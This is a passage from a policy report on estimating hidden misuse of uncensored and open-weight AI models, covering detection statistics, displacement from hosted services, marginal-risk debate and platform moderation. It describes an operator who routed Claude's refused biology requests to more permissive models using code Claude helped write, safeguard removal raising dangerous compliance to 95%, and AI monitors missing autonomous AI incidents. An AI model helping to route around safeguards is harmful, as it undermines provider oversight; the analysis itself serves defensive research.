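In another ransomware case, the attackers sent the victim a detailed analysis of the stolen data to pressure it into paying. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote the analysis. Whether an analyst counts this case as an AI-assisted attack would depend on how cautious they are, and neither choice could be shown to be wrong.

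Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can directly show. It has an interest in saying so because it sells protection against them, but its reasoning is sound, since it is rarely possible to tell from finished code how it was written. With more than 625,000 customers, Sophos also has enough incidents to study. But it is impossible to tell from its argument whether the true number of attacks is twice the proven number or a hundred times as high.

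### Why closed models dominate the record

Providers of closed models can look for misuse, and some publish what they find. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic gave the telecoms company Verizon data on 793 users confirmed to have broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The developer of an open-weight model could not produce a similar figure for people who run the model on their own computers.

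Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of biological misuse shows how much depends on this monitoring. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence from its own platform.

One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology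 requests to more permissive models.

Anthropic could follow these changes because Claude had written much of the code for them. The developer had described the work as a way to deal with excessive refusals. If the developer had written the code by hand and sent the requests to an uncensored model on a private server, Anthropic might never have learned where the requests went.

The same publication describes a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for selecting air-defence targets. The researcher also ran another model on an internal network and connected it to the software. This is rare direct evidence of a self-hosted model in weapons work, although nothing suggests that anyone had removed its safeguards. The model's use was discovered only because the researcher also used Claude.

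The biology cases are also ambiguous. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. All five cases or none of them could count as misuse, depending on the definition. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

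The published cases aren't a representative sample even of the misuse of Claude, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that public databases of AI incidents rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. About half of new uncensored models derive from Chinese ones, so many cases involving them may be in languages and places that these databases cover poorly.

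### The dark figure

Criminologists call unrecorded crime the "dark figure". *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the idea to what AI developers disclose about their own systems' behaviour. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. In these incidents AI systems acted on their own rather than being misused by users, but they show that companies can miss a good deal even on their own computers.

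One way to measure unrecorded crime, or the "dark figure", is to ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims of a crime, including crimes they never reported. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the United States complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. According to Bengio and colleagues, embarrassment and fear keep victims of AI-related crimes from reporting them.

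A victim survey can find crimes that people noticed but did not report, but it can't establish whether AI was involved.

The alternative is to ask the offenders. Researchers who study hidden populations, such as people who use illegal drugs, have developed ways to ask about things that people won't admit openly. In a randomised-response survey, each person secretly tosses a coin, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person did what the question asks about.

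Suppose 10,000 adults are asked whether they have misused an uncensored model, and 5,200 say yes. About 5,000 of them said yes because their coin flip required it. The other 200 are among the roughly 5,000 people who answered honestly, which implies a rate of 4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 2% and 6%.

This method works only for fairly common behaviour. If one adult in 1,000 had misused such a model, the expected number of yeses would be 5,005, but chance alone can easily move the total by 100 in either direction. It also depends on people trusting the coin and following the rules, which a serious criminal has little reason to do.

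Another approach is to find a few members of a hidden group and ask them to recruit others they know. It suits groups whose members meet or trade with one another, but someone who runs a model alone at home may not know anyone else who does the same.

### Multiplying up from recorded cases

The simplest way to estimate the total number of cases is to divide the number of recorded cases by the detection probability. In an invented example, investigators record 12 cases of one kind of misuse in a year. The estimated total is 40 cases if the detection probability is 30% (12 / 0.30), and 240 if it is 5% (12 / 0.05).

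Chance widens this range. If the average is 12 recorded cases a year, a single year could easily have 8 or 16, and the estimates would then run from 27 (8 / 0.30) to 320 (16 / 0.05).

The method assumes that all 12 cases are real. If the detection probability is 5%, each false case, such as the prototype ransomware that ESET announced, adds 20 to the estimated total.

The estimate also assumes that every case has the same probability of detection, which is very unlikely here. Suppose six of the twelve recorded cases involve careless offenders, who have a 30% chance of being detected, and the other six involve careful offenders, who have a 1% chance. The estimated total is then 20 + 600 = 620, far above the original range. Careful offenders account for almost all of that total, so the estimate depends mainly on the group investigators know least about.

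Analysts also need to estimate the probability of detection from data other than the recorded cases, because 12 recorded cases could be a third of the total or a twentieth. Victim surveys provide this data for consumer fraud, but nobody has measured the probability for uncensored models.

### Comparing two lists

If two organisations compile lists of cases independently, the overlap between the lists can provide an estimate of the missing detection probability. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are marked. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* traces the method to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the population of France in 1786.

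Suppose that the police have a list of 200 cases, a security company has a list of 150, and 30 cases are on both (all invented numbers). The police have caught 30 of the company's 150 cases, or 20%. If they have also caught 20% of all cases, there must be about 1,000:

N = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different cases, so about 680 would be on neither.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) describes how researchers use overlapping lists to estimate undocumented killings. The problem resembles estimating AI misuse, because the perpetrators may be the authorities who would normally keep the records. The lists are also more likely to include well-known victims and killings that happened in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses.

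AI misuse meets none of the conditions the formula needs to work. The two lists must be independent, every case must have a similar chance of appearing on a given list, and the set of cases must not change between lists. Analysts must also recognise when two entries describe the same case.

If both lists draw on the same news stories, they will share more cases than independent lists would. With an overlap of 100 cases instead of 30, the formula gives 300, even if the true total is 1,000. The two best-known public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, probably share many of their sources, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Comparing them would therefore tend to give too low a total.

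Lists from very different sources make the estimate too high. A provider's list of banned accounts and a police list of seized computers might share only five cases because they cover different kinds of offender, and the formula would then give 6,000.

Poor matching also makes the estimate too high. If analysts recognise only half of the 30 shared cases because organisations use different names for the same attacker, the estimate doubles to 2,000. The OECD monitor can also split one incident into several, since it may treat related articles published more than four days apart as separate events. The unit of counting varies too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it had.

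Changes over time have a similar effect. Attackers adopted the ARTEX hacking framework within weeks of its release, so a list from June 2026 and one from October would describe quite different groups of offenders. The small overlap between the lists would raise the formula's estimate of hidden cases.

With three or more lists, analysts can model some of the dependence between them, but they still can't estimate how many people have no chance of appearing on any list. Someone who uses an uncensored model offline, never gets caught and harms people who don't notice would be missing from every list and from the estimate.

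### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no cases can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If each of n independent trials has probability r of producing a case, the probability of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for r is about 3/n.

For example, suppose that the police examine 1,000 computers seized from fraudsters and find no sign that anyone used an uncensored model for fraud. If the examiners would always recognise such use, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3% of the computers. If they would notice only a share d of the cases, the limit becomes 3/(nd), which is 3% when d is 10%. If they would notice only one case in 500, the formula gives 150%, so the search can't rule out such use on every one of the computers.

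The method also assumes that the computers are a random sample of the ones that matter. Police seize computers from people they have caught, who may be less careful than those they haven't. A thousand computers from a single scam centre would be closer to one observation than a thousand, because the same manager probably chose the software for all of them.

The formula doesn't apply to every search that comes up empty. For example, Tech Against Terrorism's tests of more than 130 models don't show that fewer than 3/130, or about 2%, of terrorists use such models, because the group tested models, not terrorists.

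### What anyone has estimated so far

The closest thing to a published estimate concerns investment scams in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues started with the roughly 62,000 complaints the FBI received in 2025 about cryptocurrency investment fraud, a category the FBI associates with AI-generated images, video and audio. Because only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain, the researchers multiplied that number by roughly 20 to estimate 1.24 million victims.

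They say that nobody knows how many of the complaints really involved AI. Only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned it. Multiplying that number by 20 gives 88,000, about a fourteenth of the larger figure. The survey data are also old, and people who lose their savings may complain more often than victims of smaller frauds, in which case 20 is too high. Neither figure separates misuse of open-weight models from misuse of closed ones.

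Mengesha and colleagues decided that the public data on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies could not support even a judgement about the trend. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, unless better data become available. The range for misuse of uncensored models is probably wider than that. If each of the five chances in the funnel is known only to within a factor of three, their product could vary by a factor of 243 (3⁵), although all five are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

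Better data from a provider can make an estimate possible. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations with American users in 2025. The AI Incident Database had only 12 matching entries for that year, some of which covered many people. The estimate relied on figures OpenAI had published about how often its users discuss suicide and how its models respond. No such figures exist for models that people run at home.

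A useful estimate would also need a denominator, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that reported harms could double because AI systems are failing more often, because people are using them more, or because detection and reporting have improved. The denominator for self-driving cars is the number of miles they drive. For uncensored models, it could be the number of users, requests or attempted crimes, but nobody knows any of these.

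Some of the missing numbers would not be very hard to get. Police could check a random sample of seized computers for local models, using the same procedure each time. Researchers could give fraud investigators a set of cases of known origin and measure how often they recognise AI and identify the kind of model. These measurements would replace two of the invented percentages in the funnel.

### Two readings of silence

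If nobody has recorded a kind of misuse, it may be rare, or it may be common but hard to see. Suppose that 0.2% of cases become public, as in the right-hand column of the funnel table. The chance that none become public is then 82% if there are 100 cases, 14% if there are 1,000 and less than 0.01% if there are 5,000. Seeing no public cases would therefore be strong evidence against there being 5,000 cases, but almost no evidence against there being 100. If only 0.02% of cases became public, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if there were 5,000.

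*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports, with the crash reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file in California. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, although companies reported at least one crash in every month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123). The paper therefore treats a lack of recorded incidents as a limit of detection, not as proof that nothing happened. Self-driving car crashes are also easier to detect than undisclosed misuse of AI models, because they happen on public roads and involve companies that regulators can identify.

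The lack of known cases is stronger evidence that misuse is rare for some harms than for others. People would notice a mass-casualty attack, and investigators would probably search the attacker's devices, so the lack of any known attack planned with an uncensored model is fairly good evidence that successful ones are very rare. It is much weaker evidence that failed or abandoned plans are rare. In fraud cases, investigators seldom have a reason to ask which model wrote a message, so the small number of known cases is compatible with almost any true number.

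## How does hidden misuse change the overall risk?

Nobody can quantify the risk without reliable counts of misuse, but it is still possible to work out what would raise or lower it. Secrecy mostly raises it. Stronger safeguards on hosted services can also raise it if they push enough offenders onto unmonitored models.

### A simple formula

For one type of actor using one route to a model, the expected harm in a year is:

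expected harm = N × u × s × H

The risk from one type of actor using one route is N × u × s × H, where N is the number of attempts, u is the chance that an attempt gets past refusals, filters and account monitoring, s is the chance that such an attempt then succeeds, and H is the average harm when it does. The total risk is the sum of these products over every route and every type of actor, from ordinary users to states.

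The terms affect one another. A provider that lowers u on its own service may raise N on another route. A better model raises s, which may attract more attempts. The formula also includes harm that people would have done without AI, so it measures total rather than marginal risk.

### What secrecy changes

Secrecy removes chances to interrupt a plan, which matters most for long projects. Suppose a plan takes 20 sessions with a model, and the provider has a 10% chance of noticing it in each one. The offender then has about a 12% chance of finishing without the provider noticing (0.9²⁰). If the offender runs the model on their own computer, that chance rises to 100% because no provider is involved. For a scam that takes a single session, it rises only from 90% to 100%.

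Hidden misuse also weakens deterrence, so N may rise. Deterrence probably weakens most where using the model is the whole crime. Someone who makes sexual images of children and keeps them may never have to deal with another person, whereas a fraudster with a local model still has to contact victims and collect the money, and can be caught doing either.

Defenders also learn less from hidden misuse. A provider that discovers a new trick for getting past its safeguards can block it for everyone. If offenders use the trick 50 times a week, they can use it 100 times if the provider finds it after two weeks, but 2,600 times if nobody finds it for a year. With a local model, investigators may see the resulting crime but not the requests that led to it. Researchers can partly make up for this when the weights are open, by downloading and studying the same model that offenders use.

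Offenders who stay hidden can also reoffend. If each offence has a 20% chance of ending an offender's activity, they commit five offences on average, compared with 50 if the chance is 2%. Using a local model increases repeat offending in this way only where a provider's records would have helped to catch the offender.

### When tighter safeguards push offenders elsewhere

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 offenders each make one attempt a year on a hosted service. The service blocks 90% of the attempts, and 5% of the rest succeed. Another 200 offenders use uncensored models on their own computers, where nobody blocks them. Their models are weaker, so only 2% succeed. The service then improves its safeguards and blocks 99% of attempts.

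| Situation | Successes on the service | Successes on own computers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service blocks 90% | 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 | 200 × 0.02 = 4 | 9 |
| Service blocks 99%, nobody moves | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 200 × 0.02 = 4 | 4.5 |
| Service blocks 99%, 300 move | 700 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.35 | 500 × 0.02 = 10 | About 10.4 |

If nobody moves from the service to their own computer, the new safeguards halve the number of successes, preventing 4.5. Each person who moves adds 0.0195 expected successes, because their chance of success is 2% on their own computer and 0.05% on the service. The gain therefore disappears once about 231 people have moved (4.5 / 0.0195). If 300 people moved, the provider would record a 93% fall in successful misuse, although the total had risen by 15%.

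The break-even point depends heavily on how often the movers succeed. It takes 474 movers to cancel the gain if they succeed 1% of the time, but only 114 if they succeed 4% of the time, whether because they are unusually skilled or because open-weight models have improved. As open-weight models catch up with today's closed ones, displacement does more harm.

The example leaves out a good deal. All successes count as equally harmful in it, although the people most willing to move may have the worst plans. Some blocked offenders would try again on the same service, and others would give up. When someone moves, the provider also loses evidence it could have passed to the police. People can also use guarded and unguarded models together, and Bengio and colleagues warn that open-weight models may help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

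In the example, strong safeguards still reduce harm unless almost a quarter of the service's offenders move to a model whose safeguards have been removed. Many people who misuse a chatbot casually may not bother.

### Many novices or a few experts

An uncensored model can add as much harm by helping a few experts as by helping thousands of novices. Suppose novices make 10,000 attempts at a crime, and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. That adds 40 successes, or $400,000 in harm if each costs the victim $10,000. Suppose also that ten experts each attempt a harder crime once, and the model raises their success rate from 20% to 25%. That adds half a success on average, or $500,000 in harm if each success costs the victim $1 million.

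Novices and experts call for different responses. Small obstacles may stop many novices, but a lack of resources, such as laboratory materials or access to a well-defended network, matters more for experts.

Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes can have the same expected cost. If scammers cheat 10,000 people out of $500 each in a year, the loss is $5 million. A disaster that would cost $50 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year also has an expected annual cost of $5 million.

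Ten years of records would describe scams fairly well if victims reported them, but a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.9% chance of not happening in that time. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be ten times as high, but there would still be a 99% chance of no disaster in those ten years. Estimates of catastrophic risk therefore have to rely on tests of what models can do and on judgements about who would use them.

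Averages are also a poor guide to displacement when very few people are involved. A service that stops 99% of scammers has achieved a lot even if some of them move elsewhere. But if only three people in the world were seriously trying to cause a pandemic, the risk would depend on whether any of them had another route.

### Marginal risk

The idea of judging open-weight models by their marginal risk goes back largely to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who compare the risk with what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. Their method has six steps:

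1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They point out that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that open-weight models increase the risk.

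They also worked through two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. Such images existed long before open-weight image generators, and a bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them. But the new generators could be adapted to depict a particular person, many ran on a phone or laptop, and non-experts could use an adapted version once someone had shared it.

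The researchers judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models instead. They also doubted that a closed service would reliably recognise misuse, because honest security testers make the same requests.

The February 2024 judgement on software flaws now looks outdated. Open-weight models can build working exploits, and the FBI found that they were used in many of the attacks of autumn 2026. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Large companies with early access to restricted models may still have better tools than attackers, but small firms probably don't.

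The change in risk also depends on what the uncensored model is compared with. It may help a fraudster a lot compared with writing letters by hand, a little compared with using a jailbroken chatbot, and hardly at all compared with using an uncensored model released a month earlier.

Secrecy can raise the risk of misuse even when models become no more capable. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model are equally capable, so that 5% of unblocked attempts at misuse succeed with either. If the closed service blocks 90% of attempts and nothing blocks them on the open-weight model, moving to the open-weight model raises an attempt's chance of success from 0.5% to 5%. A second open-weight model of the same ability would add little risk, because people could already misuse the first one privately.

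### Small increases add up

By January 2025, there was broad consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). OpenAI applied a similar test before it published gpt-oss-120b that August. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the paper on that testing, OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm a model would add beyond what existing technology already allows, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

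Judging each open release against earlier ones lets small increases in risk accumulate, because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this approach "a slippery slope". If each release raises the risk by 5% over the previous one and developers accept any increase under 10%, every release passes. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after twenty it is more than two and a half times its original level.

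Near-simultaneous releases create a similar problem. If two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully argue that its own model adds almost no risk because the other exists, even though the two together may add a great deal.

Marginal risk is still the right test for some decisions. Withholding one model achieves little if ten others have the same capabilities, and it loses that model's benefits. But a government that wants to know whether the total risk is acceptable needs a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in a particular year. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should be willing to release.

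Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method covers only threats somebody has already thought of, and that it can't settle whether to release a model because it does not weigh risks against benefits.

### The same model in different conditions

Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They judge how dangerous an open release would be by four factors, which correspond roughly to the terms of the formula.

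| Factor | What it covers | Main effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | u |
| Threat source | Who or what could trigger the harm, including accidents and faults in the model | N |
| Enabling capability | What a capable person could get the model to do after modifying it | s |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | s and H |

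The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. Tse and colleagues consider a release unacceptable when the risk exceeds that limit. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later. For example, a model that helps someone design a dangerous genetic sequence is less of a threat once companies that make DNA to order screen every request.

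Open-weight models are used in less controlled environments, and more kinds of people can modify them. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their conclusion carries some weight because it comes from Z.ai, which would have to apply the stricter standard to its own releases.

The framework's main weakness is that it has no units of measurement. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two reviewers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to publish.

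### Larger models have more to hide

Safeguards hide more dangerous ability in large models than in small ones, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the non-profit FAR.AI, compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The researchers measured models' knowledge and willingness separately. They tested knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which were harmless enough that models rarely refused to answer. They tested willingness with 1,111 openly dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied. They then multiplied the two scores to get a rough measure of each model's usable dangerous ability.

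In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. The combined score stayed below 0.05 for most models with safeguards, whatever their size, but rose with model size when the safeguards were removed. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

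For example, if both the smallest and the largest Llama model complied with 95% of requests after alteration, their scores would be 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95) and 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95). These scores understate the difference in knowledge, because each question has four possible answers and a model guessing at random would get about 25% right. A standard correction for guessing lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to about 40%, and the largest model's from 85% to about 80%.

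A developer who tested only the released versions would therefore have seen almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest. In the formula, s rises with model size on the unmonitored route, while safeguards keep the risk on the hosted route low. The hardware that large models need limits how many people can benefit.

The study covers only two families of older models, and Dombrowski and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for others. Their score is also an indirect measure, and it overstates the danger if a model answers multiple-choice questions well but gives poor instructions. One method of removing safeguards made the models noticeably worse at answering harmless trivia questions, but another did not.

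### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

Open-weight models can also reduce risk by helping defenders, and in July 2026 the technology industry argued publicly about how much. The dispute followed the attack on Hugging Face. Hosted models had refused to help the company investigate, so it used an open-weight model instead. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it ran the model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers.

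AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept attack data and credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready before they need it, but stresses that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted services.

Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open-weight models because it is a platform for sharing them, but the case is still good evidence that they can help defenders. It isn't evidence about the harm open-weight models do, because the attackers were OpenAI's models, running in a test with their safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's Trusted Access programme. Such programmes could solve part of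 the problem without open weights if they spare vetted defenders most refusals, though defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

#### The industry letter

On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter to American policymakers. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories that day, including Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's full text. The signatories include OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

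The signatories oppose a ban on open weights, though they accept that these carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that many independent researchers can find and fix faults in an open model, whereas closed models may fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them would create single points of failure.

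Some compare downloadable AI models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison works well for finding faults but less well for fixing them, because someone who downloaded a model to help them commit crimes has no reason to install a safer version.

Many signatories would also profit from wider use of open weights. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wider use could increase chip sales for companies such as NVIDIA.

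#### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in a statement published by the company on 27 July that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models, which US officials were reportedly considering, would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

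Amodei disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks those tests should settle whether open models are riskier.

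Anthropic competes with the developers of open-weight models, but Amodei denies that protecting it from competition was ever the goal.

#### Where they disagree

Both sides oppose a ban and accept that open weights bring particular risks. They differ mainly on who gains more from access, and the answer probably varies with the type of harm. The letter's argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it before anyone exploits it. Amodei's is strongest for biology, where a defence may take years to reach everyone. Neither argument fits synthetic child abuse images well, because access to the same image generator does little to help a victim.

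The defensive benefits of open-weight models can also outweigh displacement. In the earlier example, the total rose from 9 successes to about 10.4 when 300 people moved to local models. If open-weight models helped defenders cut the success rate on both routes by about 13%, the total would return to 9. Whether they help that much is unknown, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

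## What can be detected where models are shared and run?

The developer of an open-weight model can't see who uses it, but other organisations may see part of how it is shared or used. Websites distribute the files, companies may host the model or rent out the machines that run it, and some machines accept requests from anyone on the internet. Most of these organisations can find uncensored models much more easily than they can tell whether anyone is using one to do harm.

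### Model-sharing sites

Hugging Face holds each model's files and description, the account that uploaded them and records of downloads. Uncensored models are easy to find there because most makers label them. ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models with labels such as "uncensored", and together these models were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. Unlabelled models are harder to find, though reviewers can sometimes recognise one from the training data listed on its page, as Lin and colleagues did.

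Deciding which models to take down is harder. Hugging Face bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" and models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy*. An uncensored model will write malicious code when asked, but so will some models with their safeguards intact. Applying the rule therefore depends largely on what the maker intended.

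In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in November the same maker still offered another uncensored version, which users could download after accepting conditions. A different maker described a third version as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and not the others. A site that relies on makers' descriptions learns little about what their models can do.

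The code-sharing site GitHub has a more explicit rule. It allows security tools that could also help attackers and assumes that their authors mean well, but in rare cases it may restrict a tool to disrupt an ongoing attack. Enforcing such a rule requires evidence of how people use a tool, which a site that only distributes files seldom has.

#### Scanning and testing uploads

Automated scanning works well for malware. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, a security company scans models on the site for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. In November 2026, a researcher who scanned more than 3 million repositories found malware in five uncensored models, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a repost from the Japanese site Gigazine. The victims would have been the people who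 downloaded the models. In two of the models, the malware could not run until an update 10 to 12 days after upload, so sites have to rescan files whenever they change.

Reviewers have to question a model and read its answers to find out whether it will help with a crime. A scanner can't detect this the way it detects malware, by recognising particular instructions, because the model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers.

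Testing models labelled as uncensored seems feasible. 10a Labs found that uploads of uncensored models peaked at up to 1,077 a month in early 2026. Asking each one 50 test questions would produce about 54,000 answers a month, which another AI model could grade. However, the test would mostly confirm what the makers of labelled models already advertise. Testing every upload to the site would be a much larger job. Casper and colleagues point to the number of models, the variety of their designs and the constant arrival of new ones.

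#### Complaints, removals and download records

Sites also rely on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page says that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which could deter someone from reporting a model that makes sexual images of them. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some but not all of the models that the publication had sent it links to, and did not ban the prolific users named in the article.

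Removed models can reappear on another site. When the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models of real people, users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Download records might help police trace who obtained a particular model, if the site kept them and could link them to a person. But they don't show what the person did with the file. Recording the name of everyone who downloads a model would also create a list of novelists, security testers and people with unusual sexual interests, almost none of whom have committed a crime.

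### Applications that run on the site

Hugging Face also hosts about 1.5 million small applications, called Spaces, where visitors can try a model in their browser. The operator of a Space can record visitors' requests. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), of the non-profit AI Forensics, set up image-editing Spaces that always returned an error message instead of an image, and recorded what visitors asked for.

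The researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages in a week. An AI model classed 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53) involved a minor.

This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from people trying to use a tool rather than from advertisements or download counts. But the number of people is unknown. To protect visitors, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so the requests could have come from hundreds of people or from a few dozen who kept rewording theirs after each error. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such applications because they had not advertised theirs for sexual use, but repeated attempts could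 have raised the figure.

Few operators seem to check for misuse. The researchers also had an AI model review the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their outputs, and none checked the requests or images that users submitted.

AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to filter requests and screen images itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*. The company has reportedly said that doing this across the whole platform isn't technically possible. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked whether it had tried. A few Spaces already check their own images, so the method works for some applications, but it would be harder to fit to 1.5 million applications that different people have built in different ways.

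Platform-wide filtering would also require software to examine every photograph a visitor uploaded, including ordinary family pictures. A filter that blocked abusive requests without storing the rest would intrude less than one that kept everything for later review.

### Companies that host open-weight models

A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can see their accounts, payments and requests, and the model's answers, much as the developer of a closed model can. Tse and colleagues consider identity checks and usage monitoring by model-sharing sites and hosts the main controls left after a developer releases the weights.

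How much these controls reveal depends on whether the host is willing to monitor its customers. A general hosting company may want to keep criminals away, but a service that sells privacy and a lack of refusals would lose customers by monitoring them. In the Ukrainian case described earlier, the malware sent its instructions through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the company could have examined them. The public account, however, came from Ukraine's emergency response team.

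Identity checks also cover only the host's direct customer. If that customer resells access, as with the "uncensored" subscription that ThreatDown examined, the host might see a single business account. It could still notice harmful requests but would need the reseller's help to find out who sent them.

Monitoring intrudes on the privacy of lawful customers, some of whom choose open-weight models to keep their data confidential. A law firm might accept an automated check for requests to build malware but object to a host's employees reading its case files.

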